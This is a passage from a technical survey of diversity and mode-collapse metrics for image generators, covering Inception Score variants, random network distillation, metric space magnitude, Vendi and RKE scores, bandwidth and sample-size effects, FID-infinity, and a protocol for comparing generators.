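The score still depends on ImageNet's list of classes. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) reports low scores on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, because digits rarely appear as ImageNet classes. For MNIST, the same paper replaced Inception with a classifier trained on MNIST digits. This makes the score meaningful, but training the classifier requires labelled real images.

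Two later scores were meant to use the real data's class frequencies, p(y_r), directly. *A Novel Measure to Evaluate Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) gives their formulas as

Mode Score = exp(E[KL(p(y|x) ‖ p(y_r))] − KL(p(y) ‖ p(y_r)))

AM score = E[H(y|x)] + KL(p(y_r) ‖ p(y))

Expanding the logarithms in the first formula cancels the terms containing p(y_r) and leaves exactly the Inception Score. The AM score, for which lower is better, does depend on the class frequencies in the real data. It heavily penalizes a GAN that never produces a class found in the real data, so it can detect mode dropping between classes, but it ignores variety within them.

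The Inception Score also depends on the version of the classifier and can depend on the order of the images. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with two versions of Inception-V3 and got 9.7 and 10.9, although the two were almost equally accurate as classifiers. Order can matter because the usual procedure divides the images into ten chunks and averages the chunks' scores. Barratt and Sharma report about 64 for ImageNet's validation photographs, but 1,000 equally common classes with an average entropy of 1.97 bits should give about 255. The photographs were probably in class order, with each chunk covering only about 100 classes. Shuffling the images first avoids this.

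The Inception Score is most useful as a rough check for whether a GAN trained on ImageNet, or on another dataset with a good classifier, has lost whole classes, but the class frequencies alone are easier to interpret for this. According to *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets* (2025), one common check is to train an MNIST classifier and count the digits it finds among the generated images.

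*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025) used the entropy of the class frequencies instead of a count. GANs learned MNIST digits over 60 generations, each training on the previous generation's output. The final entropy was 1.30 with no real data added and 2.20 when real images made up 20% of each training set. The maximum for ten digits is log 10, or 2.30, so these values correspond to about 3.7 and 9.0 equally common digits. The classifier's average confidence was also lower without real data, at 0.69 against 0.88. Some of the diversity measured without real data may therefore have come from unclear shapes that the classifier assigned to different classes. Reporting entropy and confidence separately makes this visible, whereas the Inception Score would combine them.

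### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) needs neither labels nor a pretrained network. It began in reinforcement learning, as a way to reward a program for reaching unfamiliar situations. Fowl and colleagues turned it into a diversity score for any set of images:

1. Split the images at random into a training part and a held-out part.
2. Create a target network with random weights and leave it unchanged.
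3. Train a second network, the predictor, to reproduce the target's outputs on the training part.
4. Measure the predictor's average squared error on each part, and compute the normalised gap

RND = (e_held − e_train)/(e_held + e_train)

5. Average this value over the last few epochs of training, then repeat with new splits and new random networks and average again.

If the images are nearly all alike, the held-out images closely resemble the training images, so the two errors are similar and the score is near 0. With more varied images, what the network learns from the training images helps less on the held-out ones, and the gap between the errors widens. Dividing by the sum of the errors removes the effect of scale. Doubling every pixel value would quadruple the squared errors of a simple linear network without making the images more varied.

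Fowl and colleagues chose random features because a network trained to classify ordinary photographs becomes less useful as the images depart from its training data, and because scores based on such networks respond to image quality as well as variety. Since its network has random weights, RND depends on no outside dataset, which makes it more fully reference-free than scores built on Inception or CLIP. Random noise also scored much lower on RND than photographs from an ImageNet class.

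The score is typically small. Among ten classes of real ImageNet photographs, Tibetan terriers had the lowest score, 0.026, and hooks the highest, 0.045. Their held-out errors were about 5% and 9% larger than their training errors, respectively. Even these two classes had slightly overlapping confidence intervals, so RND needs many repetitions to separate sets with similar diversity. It detected larger differences more clearly, and ranked BigGAN's truncated samples correctly for all ten classes tested.

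Fowl and colleagues then compared three GANs trained on ImageNet. BigGAN and SAGAN, a 2018 design that can relate distant parts of an image, generally produced more varied images than the older AC-GAN. The exception was SAGAN's images of tench, a kind of fish, which were almost uniform and had a low RND. SAGAN still had a better overall FID than AC-GAN (16.39 against 24.72), so the whole-model score did not reveal the collapsed class.

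RND also detected a lack of variety that a face-recognition network could miss. On CelebA portraits, it scored the newer RealnessGAN higher than PGGAN, whose faces tended to have the same pose and scale.

RND also suits single-image GANs, whose output is meant to be more varied than the source picture. SIFID, the version of FID for these models, gives its best score to an exact copy of the source. Fowl and colleagues generated 200 images from each of several source pictures with two such models, SinGAN and ConSinGAN. In many cases SinGAN's output was more varied, although ConSinGAN trains faster. The researchers pooled the images from different sources before splitting them, so the score also includes the differences between the source pictures. The comparison is still fair because both models used the same sources, but the scores do not measure how much variety a model adds to one picture.

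The size of the training part limits what RND can detect. Suppose a collapsed generator produces a fixed number of distinct images equally often, and the training part contains 200 draws, the default in Fowl and colleagues' experiments. The table shows how many held-out images would exactly match one in the training part.

| Different images the generator can produce | Held-out images with a copy in the training part |
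|---|---|
| 50 | 98% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 2% |

A collapse to 50 images should bring the RND score close to zero, while a collapse to 10,000 would hardly affect it. The birthday paradox test is much better suited to the second case. Training on more images would extend RND's range but change every score. With too few training images, the gap is wide for any dataset, and with too many, it is small even for a varied one. Network design and image size also affect the scores, so Fowl and colleagues recommend comparing values only within one setup.

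RND is also slow. Twenty runs on one ImageNet class took 3.85 hours on a GV100 graphics card, so testing all 1,000 classes would take about 160 days on the same card. The method makes most sense for a few direct comparisons on unusual images for which no pretrained encoder is reliable.

### Metric space magnitude

Metric space magnitude, which also originated in the study of biological diversity, replaces a Gaussian kernel's single bandwidth with a range of scales. *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations* (Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to embeddings.

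The magnitude at a scale t is the sum of all the entries of Z⁻¹, where Z is the matrix of similarities e^(−td) between each pair of embeddings and d is the distance between them. Equivalently, each image has a weight, chosen so that every image's similarities to the whole set, multiplied by the corresponding weights, add up to 1, and the magnitude is the sum of the weights. An isolated image has a weight close to 1, while the weights of all the images in a tight cluster add up to about 1.

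For two images with similarity s, the inverse has 1/(1 − s²) on the diagonal and −s/(1 − s²) elsewhere, so

magnitude = 2(1 − s)/(1 − s²) = 2/(1 + s)

If the images are at distance 1, the result depends on t as follows.

| Scale t | Similarity s | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.99 |

At a small t, the two images count as nearly one, and at a large t they count as two. Magnitude gives partly similar images a lower score than the Vendi Score does. For example, a pair with a similarity of 0.9 has a magnitude of 1.05 but a Vendi Score of 1.22.

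Measuring magnitude at several scales can show structure that a single value misses. For example, four images might form two pairs, with a distance of 0.01 within each pair and 10 between the pairs. Their magnitude is about 1.05 at t = 0.01, 2.0 at t = 1 and 4.0 at t = 500. The second value is close to the number of pairs, and the third is close to the number of images. If a GAN produces clusters of near-duplicates, the magnitude of its images should likewise stay near the number of clusters over a range of scales before rising towards the number of images.

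The molecule example from the earlier sections shows why one scale may not be enough. Suppose again that any two different molecules have a similarity of 0.14 at scale t = 1. A set of 2,500 different molecules then has a magnitude of 7.1, and a set of 250 has 7.0. At t = 5, the similarity falls to 0.14⁵, or about 0.00005, and the magnitudes become 2,204 and 247.

MagArea, one of two ways Limbeck and colleagues summarise the whole curve, is the area under one set's curve, so it is reference-free. They calculate the area from t = 0 to a cut-off shared by all the sets. To set the cut-off, they find the scale at which each set's magnitude reaches 95% of its number of images, then take the median of those scales. The user does not have to choose the cut-off, but adding another generator to the comparison can change it and therefore every score.

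MagDiff is the area between the curves of two sets, usually a generated set and a reference set. It needs the reference set for comparison but never measures the distance from a generated image to a real one, so images of neat letters could have the same curve as handwritten digits and get a MagDiff of zero. Limbeck and colleagues advise using MagDiff alongside other scores because it does not measure fidelity.

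Exact copies have no effect on magnitude, because two identical images make Z impossible to invert and duplicates have to be removed before the calculation. Limbeck and colleagues consider it desirable that a repeated observation leaves diversity unchanged, but it is a serious weakness for measuring mode collapse, since magnitude measures the range of a generator's output and not how evenly the generator uses that range. Suppose a GAN produces one face 9,901 times in 10,000 images and 99 other faces once each. After the duplicates are removed, its magnitude is the same as that of a GAN that produces the 100 faces equally often. If the faces are fully distinct, the RKE score would be close to 1 for the first GAN and 100 for the second.

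### How well magnitude works on embeddings

The direct test of MagArea used text. Limbeck and colleagues embedded sets of ten sentences that language models had generated at different temperatures. Temperature controls how random the output is. They predicted the temperature from each diversity score. MagArea gave the best predictions in 77% of resamples, and the Vendi Score usually came second. Temperature is only a stand-in for diversity, and the result may not carry over to images.

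The image test of MagDiff simulated mode dropping with real CIFAR-10 photographs and Inception embeddings. It started with 100 photographs from each of the ten classes, then replaced photographs from nine classes with more from the tenth, either emptying one class at a time or shrinking all nine together. MagDiff fell at the same rate in both versions. Recall and coverage, two reference-based scores, fell faster when the classes disappeared one at a time, and coverage hardly changed in the other version until about 70% of the photographs had been replaced.

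Limbeck and colleagues regard equal rates as correct because the same number of photographs moves in both versions, but this is debatable. Halfway through, the version that shrinks all nine classes still contains all ten types, while the other has lost four. The effective numbers calculated from the class shares are 5.3 and 4.1, so a score that distinguishes the two versions is not necessarily wrong. Coverage still reacts slowly, which is a problem for anyone who needs an early warning.

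They also simulated collapse in embeddings of graphs (networks of connected points) by replacing the members of a cluster with its centre. MagDiff tracked the loss of diversity more closely than recall or coverage did. None of these experiments measured GAN images.

Magnitude would be a reasonable choice for a few thousand images when no bandwidth is obviously right and the range of the output matters more than its balance. It has to be calculated from the full n-by-n matrix at each scale, and Limbeck and colleagues say that hundreds of thousands of images would need new approximation methods.

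Mean nearest-neighbour distance takes less computation and can also be used to look for tight clusters. It is the average distance from each image to the most similar other image. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) used it to study image models trained repeatedly on generated images. The overall variance fell only slightly, but the nearest-neighbour distance dropped early. This happens when images gather into many small clusters that remain far apart, and a score based on covariance, such as FID, could easily miss it.

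The nearest-neighbour distance can also exaggerate a loss of diversity. If every image in a set appears exactly twice, the distance is zero, even though the effective number of images has only halved. The distance also shrinks as a sample grows, because each image has more possible neighbours, so comparisons need samples of equal size.

### Mode Collapse Entropy

Researchers have tested many measures of mode collapse only on toy data or Stacked MNIST, where the modes are known. In *Quantifying Generative Stability*, Duym, Oramas Mogrovejo and Anwar (2025) argue that such tests are a poor guide to more complex images. They propose the Mode Collapse Entropy (MCE) score, which they tested on synthetic and real-world datasets.

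In one comparison, Duym and colleagues used three DCGANs that produced 96-by-96-pixel colour images. They trained the models with different batch sizes and stopped each one when its FID was close to the others'. They report two versions of the score, MCE-P and MCE-C.

| Training batch size | FID | MCE-P | MCE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.81 | 0.0955 | 0.0005 |
| 64 | 92.32 | 0.2001 | 0.0142 |
| 128 | 93.11 | 0.2280 | 0.0336 |

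Both versions rose with batch size. Between batch sizes of 64 and 128, FID changed by less than 1%, while MCE-C more than doubled. If higher entropy means that a model uses its modes more evenly, as it normally does, the model with the larger batch was more varied, despite its slightly worse FID.

The model trained with batches of 4 also used a different normalisation method, so batch size may not be the only reason for its low scores. Duym and colleagues acknowledge that all three models produced poor images. The ranking might differ among GANs with good fidelity. Calculating any entropy over modes also requires a rule for assigning images to modes. Before using MCE on a generator without reference data, a user should check whether that rule depends on labels or real images.

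## Choosing the image features, the sample size and the baseline

BigGAN has an RKE score of 492 in one published comparison and 27 in another, although both used its ImageNet images. The difference comes mainly from the kernel's bandwidth. Before scoring, an evaluator has to choose the bandwidth, which images to score together, which encoder to use, how many images to sample and what to compare the result with.

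### Scoring each class or the whole output

When a generator produces images of a requested class, an evaluator can score them one class at a time or all together. Stein and colleagues did both for DiT-XL/2, the diffusion model that Chen later tested at several guidance settings. They compared weak guidance (1.5) with strong guidance (4). Strong guidance made the images of each class visibly more alike, and people found them slightly harder to tell from real photographs.

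The per-class score is the average of 1,000 Vendi Scores, each computed on 100 images from a different ImageNet class. The overall score is the Vendi Score of 50,000 images from all classes together. The table gives results for four encoders, including MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of images.

| Encoder | Per class: real photographs | Per class: weak guidance | Per class: strong guidance | Overall: real photographs | Overall: weak guidance | Overall: strong guidance |
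|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 6.04 | 5.50 | 3.25 | 88.57 | 89.03 | 129.92 |
| CLIP | 13.74 | 10.17 | 5.72 | 36.56 | 27.61 | 31.90 |
| DINOv2 | 15.93 | 14.17 | 5.61 | 762.52 | 688.53 | 671.54 |
| MAE | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 1.17 |

With Inception features, strong guidance cut the per-class score by 41% but raised the overall score by 46%, well above that of real photographs. This is possible because the overall score combines two kinds of variety. If every class contributes the same number of images,

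overall Vendi Score = geometric mean of the per-class scores × class separation

Class separation ranges from 1, when the kernel does not distinguish the classes, to the number of classes, when images from different classes have nothing in common. Strong guidance lowers diversity within classes, but it also makes images more typical of their class, which can raise class separation by a larger factor. Dividing the overall Inception scores by the per-class ones gives a separation of about 16 with weak guidance and 40 with strong guidance. These figures are rough because the published averages are arithmetic and the two scores used different numbers of images per class.

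A small example shows the same pattern. Suppose a generator draws ten species of animal equally often. Half the images of each species show a distant animal in a meadow, and the kernel treats all meadow images as identical, regardless of species. The other half repeat a single close-up of that species. Each species then scores 2, and the whole output scores 6.3. If stronger guidance removes the meadow images, only the close-up remains for each species, so each species' score falls to 1 while the score for the whole output rises to 10.

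Stein and colleagues tested nine image representations, including raw pixels. With strong guidance, the per-class score fell for seven of them and stayed the same for two. The overall score rose for five, fell for three and stayed the same for one. With DINOv2, the overall score fell by only 2.5%, while the per-class score fell by 60%. The per-class score is therefore the better test of collapse in a class-conditional GAN. The user decides how often each class appears, so the overall score mostly reflects how distinct the classes are.

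A collapse in a single class can still go unnoticed in an average over classes. If the score of one of 1,000 classes fell from 14 to 1, the average would fall by only 0.013. It is worth listing the lowest-scoring classes separately, with sample images.

An unconditional GAN has no requested classes and determines for itself how often each type appears. Its overall score is more informative, because missing or rare types can lower it, but a gain in separation can still hide a loss of variety within types. An evaluator can create groups to check for this:

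1. Pool equal numbers of images from all the generators or checkpoints under comparison, and embed them.
2. Divide the pooled embeddings into a few dozen clusters, and look at images from each cluster to see whether the grouping makes sense.
3. Count how many images each generator has in each cluster.
4. Draw the same number of images per generator from each cluster, and compute their Vendi Scores.

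Clustering the pooled images gives every generator the same groups, so the generators' scores are comparable, which they would not be with separate clusterings. A cluster with many images from one generator but almost none from another is worth reporting in itself. For portraits, a classifier for age or pose could replace the clustering.

### What different encoders respond to

Stein and colleagues also used several encoders to repeat Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' test of influential image regions. For Inception, the influential regions in pictures of bedrooms covered a single object. For CLIP, they covered a few main features, such as the bed in a bedroom or the lips and eyes in a portrait, presumably because captions rarely describe texture. For DINOv2, they covered the important objects and the structure of the whole scene, and for MAE, they were spread widely over textures and shapes.

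Diversity scores for the real ImageNet classes followed a similar pattern. Classes that scored high with MAE tended to have varied pixels, whereas scores from CLIP and DINOv2 agreed more with those from Inception. MAE also came close to human judgements of which of two distorted image patches looked more like the original. It might therefore be suitable for detecting lost variation in texture, while DINOv2 is a better general choice for variation in content.

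MAE's scores in the table look far too low, since 50,000 real photographs count as only 1.15 images. With a cosine kernel, a score this low means nearly all the embeddings point in almost the same direction. The embeddings may still differ, and a Gaussian kernel with a narrow enough bandwidth would separate them. Evaluators should therefore judge the encoder and kernel together.

Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2 and used its "L" size, which represents images in nearly the same way as the largest version. The smaller "B" size needs about a quarter of the computation and its results correlate well with those from "L", so they suggest using "B" to monitor training and "L" for final results. Scores from the two sizes should not appear in the same comparison. Their tests all used ordinary photographs and portraits, so they offer little guidance for medical scans.

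### Do the scores agree with people?

*Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the choice of encoder affects the Vendi Score's agreement with human judgements of diversity. The study used five text-to-image models and 86 pairs of an object and an attribute, such as an apple and its colour. Raters looked at two sets of eight images side by side, counted the versions of the attribute in each set, and chose the more varied set.

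The question had to name the attribute being compared. In a pilot, the researchers built image sets with a known answer, such as one of roses in eight colours and one of eight kinds of red flower. The roses vary more in colour but less in species. In the eight-image comparisons, raters gave the expected answer only 26.7% of the time when the question named no attribute, 53.3% when it named one, and 77.9% when they also had to count.

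In the main study, the Vendi Score with a cosine kernel agreed with the raters about 65% of the time. This excludes pairs that raters considered equally varied, so guessing would give 50%. The encoders were Inception, DINOv2, CLIP, an ImageNet classifier called ViT, and PaLI, which processes images and text together. The differences between encoders were not significant. Agreement rose to about 80% in the roughly one quarter of comparisons where the raters' counts differed by more than four, and the three encoders that use only images (Inception, DINOv2 and ViT) did best there.

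Inception did well on the models' own output but poorly on the pilot sets. Albuquerque and colleagues suggest that low-variety output from the models usually consisted of nearly identical images, which Inception features capture well. In the pilot sets, one attribute stayed fixed while others changed; for example, different animals appeared against the same background. CLIP and PaLI received a text question with each image, but asking about the right attribute had no consistent advantage over asking where the Eiffel Tower is. No encoder was good at recognising pairs that the raters considered equally varied.

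These results come from sets of eight images, so they do not show how well the scores detect repetition across thousands. They suggest that common encoders can detect near-identical images but may miss the loss of a single attribute. Someone who cares about pose in portraits, for example, could build one set with many poses and few identities and another with few poses and many identities, then check which scores higher. A vision-language model may be better at comparing diversity in a single attribute. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, two sets and the name of the attribute, it matched the pilot's known answers more often than the raters did.

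### Setting the bandwidth

Published bandwidths for the Gaussian kernel differ widely. Farnia and colleagues used σ = 35 for DINOv2, 9 for Inception and 8 for CLIP. Ospanov and colleagues used 25 for DINOv2 on ImageNet, 20 for DINOv2 on FFHQ and 0.8 for SwAV on ImageNet. A published bandwidth is only a starting point, even with the same encoder. The right value also depends on whether the software rescales the embeddings. If every embedding has length 1, no two can be more than 2 apart, so with σ = 35 every pair has a similarity above 0.998.

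The table shows how bandwidth affects two idealised sets of 10,000 images. In the varied set, the distance between any two images is 63. The repetitive set has 100 types of 100 images each, and images are 20 apart within a type and 63 apart between types.

| Bandwidth σ | Vendi Score: varied set | Vendi Score: repetitive set | RKE score: varied set | RKE score: repetitive set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
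| 3 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 15 | 9,999 | 2,870 | 9,998 | 564 |
| 25 | 8,090 | 592 | 542 | 142 |
| 35 | 2,660 | 187 | 25 | 22 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With a bandwidth of σ = 3, every image counts as unique and both sets get the maximum score. With σ = 100, almost all images count as alike. The best bandwidth between these extremes depends on the score. At σ = 35, the Vendi Score still separates the two sets clearly, but RKE barely does, because the weak similarities between unrelated images dominate its average.

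The distance of 63 is realistic for DINOv2. If all pairs of BigGAN's images were that far apart, a large sample would have an RKE of about 570 at σ = 25 and 26 at σ = 35. These values are close to the scores published by Ospanov and colleagues (492) and Farnia and colleagues (27), so bandwidth alone can explain nearly all of the gap between the two scores.

Six ImageNet models appear in both papers. Their order by RKE score was the same at both bandwidths, with LDM, a diffusion model, first and BigGAN last. Their order by Vendi Score changed, with LDM first at σ = 25 but fifth at σ = 35, although the top five were within 6% of each other at each bandwidth. Bandwidth may not be the only cause of the change, because the two papers also used different sample sizes and Ospanov and colleagues approximated the score.

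An evaluator can start by measuring two typical distances on a pool of images from all the generators, one between images that a person would call near-duplicates and one between unrelated images. A useful bandwidth gives near-duplicates a high similarity and unrelated images a low one. If the score is close to the number of images for every set, the bandwidth is probably too narrow. If the score is close to 1 for sets that look different, the bandwidth is too wide. The bandwidth has to stay the same for all generators. Adjusting it for each one would cancel part of the difference, since a collapsed generator has shorter distances and would get a narrower bandwidth. Repeating the comparison at, for example, 0.7 and 1.4 times the chosen bandwidth shows whether the ranking depends on it.

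### Why the Vendi Score rises with sample size

A larger sample usually contains types of image that a smaller one missed. Farnia and colleagues prove that, for independent images from one generator, the expected logarithm of the Vendi Score never falls as the sample grows. This logarithm is the entropy of a matrix, the average outer product of the images' kernel features. Leaving out one of n + 1 images at random gives an ordinary sample of n images, and averaging the matrix over every choice of omitted image gives the matrix for the full set. Because entropy is concave, the entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies, so the full set's entropy is at least as high as the average entropy of the smaller sets.

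This holds only on average. Two fully distinct images score 2, but adding a copy of one of them lowers the score to 1.89.

Unequal sample sizes can reverse a comparison. Suppose one generator has 1,000 equally common, fully distinct types and another has 600. The first scores about 564 with 1,000 images, while the second scores about 582 with 10,000 images and so appears more varied. Equal sample sizes give the right order, but a small sample understates the difference. With 1,000 images, a generator with 10,000 such types would score about 934, only 66% more than the generator with 1,000 types.

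Farnia and colleagues used DINOv2 and a Gaussian kernel to compute the Vendi Score for real images from ImageNet, FFHQ and MS-COCO (a collection of everyday scenes). All three scores were still rising markedly at 20,000 images. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* reports that with a cosine kernel the ImageNet score had almost levelled off by 5,000 images. The paper proves that a sample size proportional to the number of kernel features is enough for the score to converge, but the cosine kernel here has 768 features and the Gaussian kernel has infinitely many.

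But a score that levels off early also stops responding to some kinds of repetition. Copying every image in a set the same number of times leaves its Vendi Score unchanged, because each distinct image still makes up the same share of the set. A set of 5,000 images that each appear twice therefore scores the same as the 5,000 images alone. If the curve is flat from 5,000 to 10,000 images, 10,000 different images will also get about the same score. The score can detect this duplication only if the curve is still rising, although a rising curve makes the score harder to interpret as a total number of types.

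The same paper proposes a truncated Vendi Score, which levels off as the sample grows, with any kernel. It keeps only the t largest eigenvalues, adds the same amount to each so that they sum to 1 again, and takes the exponential of their entropy as usual. A sample size proportional to t is then enough. For example, if the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.2 and 300 values of 0.001, the ordinary score is 15.5. Truncating at t = 2 splits the remaining 0.3 equally between the two largest eigenvalues, which become 0.65 and 0.35, and the score falls to 1.9.

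Truncation makes the score more stable by ignoring how the rest of the variety is distributed. If the tail had 3,000 values of 0.0001 instead, the ordinary score would double to 30.9, but the truncated score would still be 1.9. The truncated score cannot exceed t, and scores are comparable only at the same t. It suits comparisons of the main types in large samples but is poor at detecting the loss of many rare types.

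RKE needs no truncation. The paper proves that it converges with every kernel, and on ImageNet it nearly reached its limit with fewer than 10,000 images. Its sample-size error comes from pairing each image with itself. On average,

1/RKE for n images = 1/n + (1 − 1/n)/(RKE for unlimited images)

With 5,000 images, the estimate for a true value of 30 is about 29.8, which is close enough for most purposes. Convergence can still be slow when the kernel is narrow and the output is very varied. For example, 10,000 images give an estimate of about 5,000 when the true value is 10,000. Leaving out the self-pairs removes this error from the average squared similarity.

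### FID's sample-size error

By contrast, FID is too high in small samples and falls as more images are added. This is partly because the mean of N generated embeddings differs by chance from the generator's true mean. On average, this difference adds the embeddings' total variance divided by N to FID's squared distance between the real and generated means. The added error is zero for a generator that always produces the same image and grows as the embeddings vary more, so it penalises diversity. Errors in the estimated covariance add to the bias.

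Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, show that the expected FID is approximately

FID with N images = FID with unlimited images + K/N

where K depends on the generator. Using the same N for every model therefore does not remove the problem. They trained two DCGANs with identical designs and found that one had the better FID at some sample sizes and the other at others. The slopes also varied widely between StyleGAN, BigGAN and other models, but these had different training data, so the two DCGANs are the cleaner comparison.

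Because the error is proportional to 1/N, a straight line can remove most of it. The corrected score is called FID-infinity:

1. Generate a pool of 50,000 images.
2. Draw random subsets of 15 different sizes, and compute the FID of each against the same reference set.
3. Plot the FIDs against 1/N and fit a straight line.
4. Read off the value of the line at 1/N = 0.

The table gives an invented example with two points per generator.

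| Generator | FID with 10,000 images | FID with 50,000 images | FID-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| B | 11.8 | 10.6 | 10.3 |

Chong and Forsyth also used latent vectors from a Sobol sequence, which covers the latent space more evenly than independent random draws. For DCGAN, this cut the standard deviation of repeated FIDs from 0.058 to 0.044. Sobol sampling requires control over the latent vectors, so it won't work with a service that returns only images. The Inception Score has a similar error in the other direction and can be extrapolated in the same way.

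Stein and colleagues found that FID-infinity had less bias than FID but still fell as they added images. They reduced the reference set along with the generated set, whereas Chong and Forsyth kept the reference set fixed, which may explain part of the difference between their results. With DINOv2 features, 20,000 images gave the same relative error as 50,000 images with Inception features.

The two papers disagree about how much this matters. Chong and Forsyth call every comparison at a fixed N unreliable, while Stein and colleagues recommend ordinary Fréchet distances because a bias of similar size across models would not affect the ranking. Chong and Forsyth's view is too strong when two models are far apart, because the error at 50,000 images cannot reverse a large gap. When models are close, as the two DCGANs were, relying on ordinary Fréchet distances is risky and extrapolation is worth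 the extra work.

Image processing can also change the score. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* reports that common software libraries resize images inconsistently, often with visible artefacts, and that such choices can lead to vastly different FIDs. The clean-fid library offers a standard procedure. Reference-free scores that use an encoder also need consistent image processing.

### A protocol for comparing generators

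The following procedure covers most comparisons:

1. Write down the encoder and its version, the image size, the resizing method, the kernel, the bandwidth and the order of the score before looking at any results.
2. Choose one sample size n for all generators. For per-class scores, use the same number of images in every class.
3. Draw at least five fresh batches of n images from each generator, at the same truncation setting, and score each batch.
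4. Report the mean with a 95% interval.
5. Repeat with n/2 and n/4 images, and plot the scores against sample size.
6. Describe a score that is still rising as the score at n images, without treating it as the generator's total number of types.

Farnia and colleagues used five random subsets per sample size for their model comparisons. Suppose five batches score 212, 208, 215, 210 and 205. Their mean is 210 and their standard deviation is 3.8, so the 95% interval for the mean is 210 ± 2.78 × 3.8/√5, or about 210 ± 4.7. If the batches come from a fixed pool and overlap heavily, their scores will be too similar and the interval too narrow.

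There is a mathematical limit on how far a single Vendi Score can stray from its expected value, but it is too loose to replace repetition. For 10,000 images, it allows the logarithm to be off by 0.27 with 95% confidence, which means a score about 30% too high or 24% too low. (Farnia and colleagues print a simplified limit about half as large, but it does not follow from their own definition.)

The interval accounts only for the random choice of images. A claim that one *training method* gives more variety than another should also rest on several training runs of each method, because runs of the same method can differ.

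Albuquerque and colleagues counted how many of their 86 categories each model won and tested whether the split could be due to chance. If there are no ties, a model needs to win about 53 of the 86 for the difference to be significant at the 95% level. As a further check, an evaluator could do the same with the classes of a conditional GAN, which would prevent a few extreme classes from deciding the result.

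### Baselines when there are no real images

A Vendi Score of 300 means little without a baseline. If no real images are available, the baseline has to be the score of another generated set.

Earlier checkpoints of the same GAN are the easiest baseline, since the encoder, image size and subject all match. Using the same latent vectors at every checkpoint should make changes easier to see, because it removes the variation caused by sampling different vectors. A sudden drop in measured diversity is a good reason to look for collapse. A gradual fall is harder to interpret, since early checkpoints often produce malformed images that differ in meaningless ways, and training may have removed them. The evaluator should look at images from both checkpoints before calling the earlier one more diverse.

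Comparing a model's score with those of other models can show whether it is unusually low. The other models should produce the same kind of image at the same size, and ideally the evaluator should compute their scores instead of copying published ones. The comparison only ranks the models, and they may all share the same weakness.

The evaluator can also deliberately reduce the variety of a generator's output and check that the score falls. An evaluator with access to the latent vectors can do this by truncation, as Fowl and colleagues and Chen did. Ospanov and colleagues generated 30,000 portraits at each of several truncation settings of StyleGAN3, a 2021 GAN, and found that both the Vendi and RKE scores rose as the range of latent vectors widened. Small steps between settings are the most informative. If the intervals for settings of 1 and 0.9 overlap but those for 1 and 0.8 do not, the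 evaluator knows roughly how large a loss must be for the set-up to detect it.

Duplication needs only the images. For example, the evaluator can replace 5% of a batch of 10,000 images with copies of one image. The table shows the expected fall if the other images are all different. It first uses a kernel that gives unrelated images a similarity of 0, then the varied set from the bandwidth example at σ = 35.

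| Score | Fall with no similarity between unrelated images | Fall with σ = 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi Score | 27% | 22% |
| RKE score | 96% | 6% |

RKE detects a single repeated image far better than the other score in the first case, but worse in the second. A quick duplication test would reveal this before the evaluator relied on the wrong score. Trying several patterns, such as one image copied 500 times and 500 images each copied once, helps because a score can respond to one and miss the other.

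Truncation and duplication do not imitate the loss of a whole type, so the evaluator can test for that by removing one cluster from the pool and refilling the batch from the others. Ospanov and colleagues did the reverse with labelled images, adding digits one at a time and then ImageNet classes, and both scores increased.

A developer who still has the training data can prepare a baseline for later users by deliberately training weaker models. Farnia and colleagues trained StyleGAN-XL, a large 2022 GAN, on all of ImageNet, half of it and a tenth of it. The Vendi Score fell from 2,203 with the full dataset to 1,432 with half and 255 with a tenth, and RKE fell from 31 to 21 and 15. If the training data must stay private, the developer could release images from such models alongside the GAN. Nobody knows how much variety each model should have lost, so these images can only be used to test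 whether a score ranks the models in the expected order.

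## Reading FID and reference-free scores together

A generator can do well on FID and badly on a diversity score, or the reverse, without either score being wrong, because FID compares generated images with real ones, while the Vendi and RKE scores compare generated images with each other. A small example with exact answers shows what different combinations of scores can mean.

### Three generators with known faults

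Suppose the real data contain ten types of image, each in two styles, and all 20 combinations are equally common. Images of the same type and style are identical. Generator A makes only five of the types, in both styles. Generator B makes all ten types, but only one style of each. Generator C makes twenty types that do not occur in the real data.

One encoder has a feature for each combination of type and style, which is 1 for images of that combination and 0 for all others. Another encoder ignores style and has one feature per type. The Vendi Score uses cosine similarity, which for both encoders is 1 when two images have the same features and 0 otherwise.

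| Source of the images | Type and style: FID | Type and style: Vendi Score | Type only: FID | Type only: Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| A: five types, both styles | 0.627 | 10 | 0.669 | 5 |
| B: ten types, one style each | 0.627 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C: twenty wrong types | 2.0 | 20 | 2.0 | 20 |

The first FID for generator A is 0.627. Ten of A's features average 0.1 and the other ten average 0, while all 20 average 0.05 in the real data. Each average is therefore off by 0.05, so the squared distance between the means is 20 × 0.05² = 0.05. The total variance is 0.9 for A and 0.95 for the real data. Both sets vary in nine shared directions, and the variance in each is 0.1 for A and 0.05 for the real data, so the trace of the shared term is 9 × √(0.1 × 0.05) = 0.636. FID is then 0.05 + 0.9 + 0.95 − 2 × 0.636 = 0.627.

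The sum is the same for B, which also makes ten of the 20 combinations. These features do not encode which combinations share a type, so mode dropping and intra-mode collapse get the same value on both scores. Computing the Vendi Score within each type separates them, giving 2 for each of A's five types and 1 for each of B's ten.

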